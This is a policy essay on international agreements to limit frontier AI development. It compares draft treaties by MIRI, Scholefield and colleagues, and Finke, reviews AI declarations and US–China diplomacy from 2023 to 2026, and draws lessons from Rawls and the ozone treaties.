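A treaty can change what each state expects from cheating, though it can't do much about how dangerous AI is. Take the first row again, and suppose that inspectors catch and stop half of all secret projects before they produce any gain or harm. The cheating state's average gain falls from 2 points to 1, which is still a reason to cheat. If a state that is caught also loses 3 points in trade or reputation, the average becomes −0.5. At a 90% chance of detection, a penalty of a quarter of a point would be enough to make the average negative, so good inspections can make up for weak penalties.

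Inspections also help the honest state, whose average loss falls from 6 points to 3. Penalties help it less, because there may be nobody left to impose them if both states cheat.

Three recent proposals use these tools differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop the most advanced AI development, probably for decades. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional treaty, under which development continues unless auditors find the risk unacceptable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a limit like MIRI's and discusses how it should end.

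| Proposal | Trigger | Verification | Enforcement | How the limits end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training above a fixed amount of computing, and research that would make the limit useless | Registered chips, inspectors in data centres, intelligence services, whistleblowers | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force as a last resort | When experts agree that superintelligence can be made safe, and other conditions are met |
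| Scholefield and colleagues | Computing above a threshold brings audits, and an unacceptable risk brings a pause | Government safety institutes test models, and cloud companies report large customers | Each state must make its own developers pause | Model by model, when the auditors are satisfied |
| Finke | A limit on training, like MIRI's | Left to other proposals | Mainly the damage to a cheat's reputation | After five years, or seven if the parties extend it |

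### Where each proposal draws the line

All three start from *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is a rough guide to danger, but it can be measured in advance. A list of forbidden abilities can't start the process by itself, because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training.

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either country can refuse. Smaller runs need no approval. Sixteen of the leading chips of 2025, which together cost about $500,000, would reach the lower limit in a week and the upper one in two years. Several existing models were trained with more operations than the upper limit allows, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models but could not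 substantially retrain them.

The draft treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove what a developer intended. This is probably the draft's most useful idea for the sample clause.

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes set the figure and revise it regularly. A revisable threshold is sensible, but if each state's institute could press for the number that suited its own companies, the states would keep renegotiating it.

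The bigger problem is that better training methods need less computing. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 27 times as much. A single invention can have an even larger effect. The *transformer*, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, while allowing work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis.

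This is logical, but it demands much more than a limit on data centres. Governments would have to tell scientists what they may not study and decide which improvements count as general. The draft cites nuclear secrecy laws as a precedent, but only a few governments ever had much nuclear research to keep secret, while AI researchers publish openly and work all over the world.

### What inspectors can check now, and what needs research

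The Cold War agreements that worked best covered things the other side could see. Some parts of AI development are like this.

| What the parties want to know | What they could do now | What needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Where the big data centres are | Satellites, heat and electricity records can reveal sites with 100,000 advanced chips, and probably 10,000 | Reliable ways to find groups of 1,000 or fewer |
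| Where new chips go | Customs and financial records, and inspectors at the few factories that make them | Built-in location tracking |
| What the chips are doing | Inspectors on site, cables too slow for large-scale training, or switching the chips off | Secure remote monitoring built into the chips |
| Whether people are doing banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | A way to find a small team with ordinary computers |
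| Whether a model is safe | Tests that reveal some dangerous abilities, and audits of security and management | Tests that can show the absence of danger |

Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible methods for tracking hardware, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally devices built into chips. MIRI's researchers rely on an estimate that chip-based monitoring able to resist covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months. In the meantime, their draft agreement would require every group of more than 16 leading chips to be in a declared facility within 120 days.

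Checking that nobody is training a new system is easier than checking how an existing one is being used. A data centre running an approved model for customers looks much like one using the same model to design its successor. MIRI's researchers thought this was manageable in August 2025 because models then did not seem able to advance AI research much. That assumption weakens as companies hand more of their research to AI, and inspectors under a later treaty would have to check how people use AI as well as how they train it.

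The last row of the table is the weak point of the conditional treaty. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is an immature science. Small changes in the wording of a test can alter the result, and the British government's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. They also cite the analyst Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. An institute might therefore have alarming results and still be unable to persuade its government to stop a national champion.

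Testing a model's inner workings requires access to company secrets, so each national institute may be able to test only models from its own country and would have to trust the others' results. In the assurance game, the two sides lack that trust. Joint testing would help. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that joint experiments and cross-border checks of capabilities have begun on a preliminary basis, in areas such as AI's role in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. These efforts fall far short of letting a rival's experts examine a company's best model.

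### Who enforces the rules, and who loses by them

MIRI's draft treaty gives most of the power to an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. The council appoints the head of the technical body, and either member can veto that body's decisions. Both must also approve any surprise inspection, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country gather its own intelligence, but then the treaty adds little to the monitoring the two could already do of each other.

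The council has much more power over everyone else. If sanctions fail, the draft allows "Protective Actions" against countries that are developing superintelligence, whether or not they have signed. These could include sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The draft forbids annexation and requires a public explanation, but a medium-sized country would still be promising to obey rules that two other countries interpret, and could ultimately face force if it broke them. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, responded to Sears by asking whether his idea would mean "safeguarding humanity or globalising power", and this part of the draft raises the same question.

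MIRI's researchers reply that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. That is a good reason to prefer some agreement to none, but it doesn't show that two governments should run the agreement. A third country might reasonably want a vote on the council before giving up its own programme.

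The other main objection is that people would lose the benefits of better AI. The draft leaves existing models in use and encourages specialised work on medicine and materials. That would satisfy someone who mainly wants better cancer drugs, but not someone who shares Bostrom's hope that superintelligence could end ageing. The researchers also accept that the United States would give up its technological lead and that industry and financial markets would suffer. In the game, the leading state could win more than 4 points, so it will hold back only if it is more afraid or better compensated.

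Scholefield and colleagues think that trade and shared benefits are the most promising incentives. MIRI's draft uses them too, because only members could buy AI chips freely. If membership were worth 3 points to each state, then even in the first row a state would get 3 points when both hold back and 2 when it races alone. Cutting off trade is also the gentlest form of enforcement, since a country that leaves loses its supplies without anyone attacking it. This works only while the members control the chip supply, and China is developing its own chip industry.

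Under the conditional treaty, the parties give up less. Companies can keep building as long as they satisfy the auditors, and each state enforces the rules at home. These terms make the treaty easier to sign but easier to evade. It also leaves out the exemption that some earlier proposals gave to an international laboratory, so no one would be allowed to build what others could not.

### How to leave, and when to stop

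Finke distinguishes between ending an agreement because it has achieved its purpose and ending it because one party wants to leave although it hasn't. He looked at eight earlier agreements or groups of agreements, including those on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specified when it would have achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state could withdraw.

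He then graded seven possible ways to end the ban by how accurately they track the danger, how easy they are to verify, how much freedom they leave states and whether they have worked before. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it would expire whether or not AI had become safer. Progress in safety research tracks the danger most accurately but is harder to measure. Counting AI accidents is easier, but someone who wanted the ban to continue could cause some deliberately.

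Finke recommends a compromise in which the limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them lapse. A state could also withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

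The weakness is that the limits expire unless the parties agree to extend them. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension, and its rival would expect this. In the repeated game, states hold back because they value what they would gain in later years, and a known final year removes that reason. Finke recognises part of the problem, noting that developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the last months preparing. It would be safer for the limits to continue until the parties agree to change them, with a fixed date for reviewing the evidence.

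That makes the right to withdraw more important. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state usually cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, because withdrawal has caused so much trouble. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind, and left in 2003, though many governments still don't accept that it did so legally. But few governments would sign a permanent promise about a technology that changes every few months.

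Four months' notice may also be too short. It would suit a state that still has to build a data centre, but a member that already has one could prepare its training run in advance and start on the day its withdrawal took effect. The limits and inspections should therefore continue throughout the notice period, and a year's notice would give the other members more time to persuade it to stay. MIRI's draft requires both council members to approve sales of chip-making equipment, in case a country joins, builds up a chip industry and then leaves.

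### Rewriting "no state will permit"

The opening article of MIRI's draft covers all three readings of "no state will permit". Each party would refrain from developing superintelligence, prohibit and prevent its development within its jurisdiction, and assist or at least not impede "reasonable measures" against countries outside the agreement. The wording of the first two duties resembles that of the 1963 test ban. The third would oblige a signatory not to interfere while others attacked a state that had promised nothing, so the sample clause should replace it with a duty not to help.

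Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have to stop dangerous companies, because the right to life and the precautionary principle together oblige governments to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. The precautionary principle says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm may be irreversible. If they are right, the clause would only spell out an existing duty, which would also cover states that never signed. But they accept that lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires, and a general duty to regulate doesn't specify which systems a government must stop, so it is better to write the obligation down.

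The clause might now read: "No state will train or run an AI system with an ability on the agreed list, or help anyone else do so, until the joint panel finds that the system will not cause human extinction or become impossible for people to stop. Until then, each state will prohibit and prevent such training and use everywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Each state will declare all training above the agreed size and open it to inspection."

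The second sentence makes the first enforceable. Inspectors would watch every large training run, and if a listed ability appeared, the developer would have to stop until the panel had decided. Undeclared training above the agreed size would itself be a breach, whatever the system could do, so neither government would have to prove that the other had been trying to build something uncontrollable.

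A strict promise to "prevent" violations would put a state in breach whenever a company deceived its regulators. As with incident reports, an annex should protect a government that admits a violation. A state would not be in breach if it discovered the violation, reported it within a few days and stopped it. A state that reported its own companies' violations would also give its rival evidence that it meant to hold back, which is more useful in the assurance game than another declaration that survival matters.

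## Judging what has been agreed on AI from 2023 to 2026

Nobody has signed a treaty like the one that MIRI's researchers drafted, but scientists, companies and governments have put their names to many statements about AI since 2023. Anyone who wants to cite one of them as a precedent should ask four questions:

- Who signed it, and who refused?
- What does it oblige the signatories to do?
- Did they give human survival or human control as their reason?
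- What have they done since?

Who signed matters because a promise not to build something means little from people who could not build it. The stated reason matters because governments also sign AI declarations about schools, languages and electricity use, which are not evidence that they agree on survival as a minimum. Conduct matters too, because the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then expanded its weapons programme. The table covers the first three questions for eight texts.

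| Text | Who signed | Who stayed out | What it obliges | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | LeCun, among others | Nothing | Survival |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Russia, which was not at the summit | Studying the risks and meeting again | Catastrophic harm, including problems of control |
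| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, one of them Chinese | Most Chinese developers | Setting risk limits and not building models that exceed them | "Severe risks" |
| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | The US and China | Other nuclear powers | Keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands | Human control of nuclear weapons |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | The US and the UK | Nothing specific | Mainly access and sustainability |
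| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | More than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates | Heads of the leading AI companies | Nothing for signatories, who ask governments to act | Several dangers, including loss of control |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientists, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities | Heads of the leading AI companies | Nothing for signatories, who ask for a ban | Several dangers, including extinction and loss of control |
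| A Coruña declaration on military AI, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | The US and China | Following 20 non-binding principles | Human responsibility for weapons |

### What scientists and company heads signed

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement rests on survival more plainly than any other text in the table. It was also easy to sign, because it didn't oblige anyone to do anything. Two weeks before it came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked US senators for an agency that would license the most powerful systems. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", though he may still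 have agreed with the statement.

The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, asks for much more than the 2023 sentence did. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton and Bengio, but the company heads who had signed the 2023 sentence did not. Support for the aim largely disappeared among people who would have to stop work under a ban, though it held up among those who would lose little.

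The company heads may have had better reasons than money. They may think a ban would be impossible to enforce, or that "consensus" is too vague a condition. Researchers are so divided about the risk of extinction that a consensus on safety is a long way off, and the statement does not specify how many of them would have to agree.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the only one of the three with a deadline. Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers suggested examples, including a ban on systems that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of them, but left the choice of lines to governments. This helped the organisers collect signatures from people who would have chosen different lines.

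In early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, there is no such agreement. Given Trump's hostility to international regulation, the deadline will almost certainly pass without a text that includes the United States. The deadline was always ambitious. Negotiators needed nearly three years to get from the first American draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to its signing, even though everyone had already seen what nuclear weapons could do.

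### What governments signed

The Bletchley Declaration is still the widest agreement in which governments named control as a problem. The signatories recognised possible "unintended issues of control", but they did not mention extinction and none promised to stop anything. They carried out the parts that required little of them. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, and Bengio led the work on the first International AI Safety Report. In 2025 both countries dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, but the institutes kept testing models.

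At the follow-up summit in Seoul, companies promised more than any government had. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This is close to a survival minimum in form, but each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has kept to it, so even the least cautious signatory decides how strict its own promise is.

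The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit statement, but they had nearly opposite complaints. US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Since the statement was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, the refusals don't show what either government thinks about human survival.

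The United States did sign a year later in New Delhi, where more than 80 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration centered on voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

Support for agreements on military AI has shrunk. More than 60 countries, including the US and China, backed a modest call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number backed a blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, only 35 countries signed a set of principles, and neither the US nor China was among them. The principles asked for human responsibility over AI weapons, clear chains of command and proper testing. They were not legally binding, but the largest military powers still seem to have been unwilling to accept them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said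 governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

The Biden–Xi understanding is the narrowest text in the table and one of the best. The two presidents affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their written summaries of the meeting. The rule is easy to understand, and the two governments that accepted it had the power to break it. But nobody can verify compliance, and as far as outsiders know, neither side had to change anything to comply. The 1963 hotline also required little of either side.

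### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to launch new talks on AI safety at their summit in Beijing in May. The Biden administration had held one round with China in Geneva in 2024. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A government can therefore want a dialogue without trusting the other side, and China can likewise use the talks to learn about the United States.

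On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi arrived in Washington three days after the New York meeting. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said that the development of AI must always be under human control.

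The summit produced a short text in two versions, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House and China's State Council each announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, another exchange and a channel for incidents. The versions differ mainly in the technology's name and in whether the next exchange would happen "by" or "in" November. Because the two rivals published nearly the same sentences, an outsider can be fairly confident that they agreed to them.

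The leaders agreed to very little, however. The White House gave no starting date for the channel, and InfoCom, a Greek technology magazine, noted that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders finished their two days without a formal AI agreement.

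According to Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, Trump then told reporters that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead, that it would stay ahead, and that the two leaders had not spent much time on the subject. Within a week he had described China both as wanting to leave AI alone and as wanting to stop it. The Chinese version of the text supports neither description.

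### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. He spoke of an agreement to set up the incident channel, so it was apparently not yet running. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) observes. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

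Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and what they agreed about AI depends on whose account one reads.

*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report attributes this statement only to Xi and does not mention military decisions.

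Bessent said on the business channel CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first of these rules but probably not the second.

VOA reported that no written statement after the talks contained either version. The omission does not amount to a denial, and Xi's general remark is compatible with what Bessent said. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anybody would monitor it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at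 once or would have to confirm every strike. Both governments put the 2024 understanding in writing, though it covered only nuclear weapons. The 2026 one covers far more but rests on one minister's television interview. Until Beijing confirms it, a drafter should cite it as Bessent's report of a conversation.

Trump added a third account at a press conference on 20 November. He said the technology might be "too super", and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of their content or timing. He also told a Fox News reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Days earlier he had rejected "globalist regulation". He may have changed his tone for a different audience,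 but the statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by a world body and not to a bargain between two presidents. If so, a bilateral agreement is the only kind achievable for now, and every other country would be affected by terms it didn't negotiate.

On the same afternoon in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, signed a four-point declaration whose last point repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 sentence about nuclear war. These leaders can therefore put a sentence about survival in writing. There is no equivalent sentence about AI yet, and Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) does not mention AI. The declaration demands little, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

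### Why neither government accepts slowing down

None of these texts commits either government to slowing AI development. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". Xi asks for human control and safety cooperation but has not offered to limit China's own developers.

The United States may not become more willing to limit AI development as its lead grows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian rivals, and should therefore make that lead as large as possible. But in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead would ever feel large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese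 models have consistently scored months behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up, often by treating its ambitions as achievements or its resources as capabilities. Qian concludes that the fear of China catching up is more psychological than technical.

That may be too dismissive, since a government that stops first can't be sure that its rival has published its best models. But the argument is right that the policy is a trap, with no stopping point unless someone sets one in advance. China's position makes this worse. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. So the leader never feels safe enough to slow down, and the follower won't accept a limit that would preserve the gap while it thinks it can close it. McGuire suspects that September's modest results are close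 to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

### What broad support shows

The signatories of the superintelligence statement include Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Prince Harry; and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Political coalitions this wide are rare. Some members of Congress now make the same demand. For example, VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

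The signatures of both Bannon and Rice are good evidence that the aim is thin, since neither has converted the other. The statement's introduction makes signing easier by listing worries that range from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security and extinction, so each signatory can sign because of just one. The statement is a large incompletely theorized agreement, with the weakness Stix and Maas described. If a company produced convincing evidence that its system was safe, someone who had signed for fear of extinction might be satisfied, while someone who had signed to protect jobs would not.

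Breadth of support is also weak evidence that signatories would accept losses for a ban, since very few of them would lose their business or their country's lead under one. A shorter list that included two presidents and five chief executives would matter more than 100,000 names without them.

Polls are more useful when the question includes a trade-off. Americans overwhelmingly say they want human control of AI, but that question alone gives them little reason to say no. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute commissioned for its statement, 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be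 built. About 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

These results suggest that the public accepts some delay in principle, though a campaign group paid for the second poll, and its 64% includes both people who would wait and people who would refuse for ever. The questions also omit the hardest part of the choice, whether the United States should slow down if China does not. Large majorities in the Gallup survey thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. Respondents who accept slower progress have also not yet lost a job, a pension gain or a new medicine because of it.

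In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters in both parties opposed the unrestrained building of data centres, KJZZ reports. Their complaints were mostly about noise and pollution, not human survival. Still, a campaigner who fears superintelligence and a farmer who dislikes the hum could support the same limit. But local bans tend to move data centres to the next county, and Trump has promised penalties for companies that build abroad.

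### What exists in words, procedure and conduct

Both governments say that humans should control AI, but the only joint sentence they have published about human control of a particular decision is the 2024 one on nuclear weapons. Governments representing most of the world's population agreed at Bletchley that AI could do catastrophic harm. But none of the government-signed texts in the table mentions human extinction, so the only support for the survival half of the minimum comes from statements by private individuals.

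On procedure, the United States and China have held a dialogue and promised an incident channel. Their armed forces have done more. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and a maritime group met in Shanghai later that month to reduce unsafe encounters. These talks resemble the naval agreement of 1972, and they could be used to warn the other side about an AI system that had entered a military network. But a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing revealed after the September summit, has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it.

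No government has given up an AI capability because of any of these texts. Five days after the Washington summit, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. Neither plan breaks the understanding that Bessent described, since an officer could still approve each major operation, but both shorten the time the officer has to think. Trade relations have worsened again since Shenzhen. Beijing called the new chip restrictions "economic coercion", and the US government warned American companies that doing business in China had become riskier, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

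Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami later in December. Signs of progress there would be a starting date for the incident channel, a threshold for using it, and one sentence about military AI that appears in both governments' written accounts.

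## Building on a minimal agreement or getting stuck at it

The dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 requires little of either country. One prediction is that officials who begin by exchanging incident reports will get to know each other, collect data that both sides believe, and become willing to accept stricter rules. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution leaned towards this view when she told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Another prediction is that the agreement will never go beyond what the least willing party accepts, and that politicians will point to it when voters ask for more. The study of treaties supports this prediction, as does Chris McGuire's assessment that the September results may be near the most that current relations allow.

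### How toleration became more than a truce

Rawls asked how a truce between enemies could turn into a principle that both believe in. After the Reformation, Catholics and Protestants accepted religious toleration only because the alternative was endless civil war. Such truces could fail. Henry IV of France granted his Protestant subjects limited rights in the Edict of Nantes in 1598, and his grandson Louis XIV, who had much less to fear from them, revoked it in 1685.

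In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) described a *constitutional consensus*, a stage between a truce and an overlapping consensus. At this stage citizens accept rules such as free elections and freedom of speech as principles, and no longer drop them when power shifts. But they have no shared idea of why the rules are right, and their agreement covers little beyond political procedure. The agreement deepens because parties that want a majority have to persuade people who don't share their religion, so they learn to argue from ideas of fairness that others can accept. It broadens because new disputes force them to work out what the rules imply.

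People can become attached to the rules before they have a theory of them. Rawls thought that most people never work out whether toleration follows from their religion, merely fits with it or contradicts it. They can value toleration for the peace it brings, and if they later notice a contradiction, many will adjust their religion. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) restated the psychology behind this, in which people who see others deliberately keeping to fair arrangements tend to trust them, and trust them more as the arrangements go on working. He also suggested that it is hard to believe that people you have long cooperated with are damned.

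Pope Boniface VIII proclaimed in 1302 that there was no salvation outside the Church, and the Catholic Church recognised a general right to religious freedom only in 1965, at the Second Vatican Council. By 1998 Rawls counted post-Vatican II Catholicism among the religions that can support constitutional democracy. An AI agreement that took centuries to mature would be of little use.

The mechanism also depends on conditions that rival states lack. Rawls was describing citizens who grow up under the same institutions, whereas American and Chinese officials share no parliament in which they have to win each other's votes. Trust also depends on seeing others behave well, and outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI company. However, *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* argues that self-interested reasoning can produce moderation and regard for others, which Rawls attributed only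 to moral reasoning. If so, a truce could improve without either side changing its moral views.

Two of Rawls's observations are useful for drafting an agreement even if states never reach a moral consensus. He thought that elaborate and speculative calculations make people with opposed interests suspicious of one another's arguments, so a rule based on a simple public test is more likely to win loyalty than one based on estimates of extinction risk. He also thought that refusing to settle the basic terms for good shows a readiness to resume the quarrel when conditions are more favorable. Finke's plan to let the limits on AI expire after five years would invite states to suspect one another of that readiness.

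### The ozone treaties, 1985–2016

The strongest evidence that a small agreement can grow comes from the treaties on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, countries promised to study the problem and share data, but did not limit CFCs. They also asked for further talks on controls. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

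| Year | Agreement | Limits on the main CFCs in industrial countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | None |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, a 20% cut from 1993 and a 50% cut from 1998 |
| 1990 | London meeting | A 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997 and a complete phase-out by 2000 |
| 1992 | Copenhagen meeting | A 75% cut from 1994 and a complete phase-out by 1996 |

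The Montreal Protocol covered eight chemicals in 1987 and covers nearly 100 today. In 2016 the parties extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but warm the climate. Every member of the United Nations has joined. The world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it once used, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the planet to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

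The first agreement gave the parties regular meetings, people who knew the subject and a place to take new evidence. That helped, but it also mattered that the evidence became alarming and the chemicals turned out to be replaceable. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, earned only a few per cent of its revenue from them and expected to sell the substitutes. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

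AI companies have no comparable substitute for their most capable models. The nearest equivalent would be specialised systems that brought in most of the same revenue but had none of the abilities on the agreed list. If developers could sell such systems, a survival agreement could probably become stricter quickly, and research on them might help a treaty as much as another round of talks.

### Underdal's law of the least ambitious program

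The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal gave the pessimistic prediction its best-known form in 1980. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, by Hovi and Sprinz, sets out his three assumptions: international decisions usually need everyone's consent, governments choose by weighing the consequences they expect, and each cares only about its own gains and losses. If these hold and governments judge a measure only on its merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party."

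Suppose five states would accept cuts of up to 100%, 80%, 50%, 30% and 10% in some dangerous activity. A treaty that needs all five can cut it by only 10%. If any three could decide for everyone, the cut could be 50%.

Underdal accepted that arguments, payments and pressure can move a reluctant party, and he later added that only states indispensable to the agreement have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force without the United States. The ozone talks fit this softer version of his law. American negotiators first asked for an eventual cut of 95%, the European Community wanted little more than a freeze, and the two sides settled on 50%.

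Hovi and Sprinz found further limits to the law. Many bodies that can decide by majority vote often don't. In a database of environmental agreements, the rules required unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, but the parties decided that way in 79%. More importantly, a unanimity rule also protects measures already in force. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the sanctions existed, any one of them could veto ending them, so the most enthusiastic state had the final say instead of the least enthusiastic.

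Underdal's law would apply in its strictest form to an AI agreement between the United States and China, because neither country can be left out and even a majority vote would require both. Underdal's third assumption is also too optimistic here. Each government regards the other's gains in AI as its own loss, so either might reject a rule that would make both safer if it helped the rival more. The observation about sanctions is another reason to keep the limits in force when the parties fail to agree on changes.

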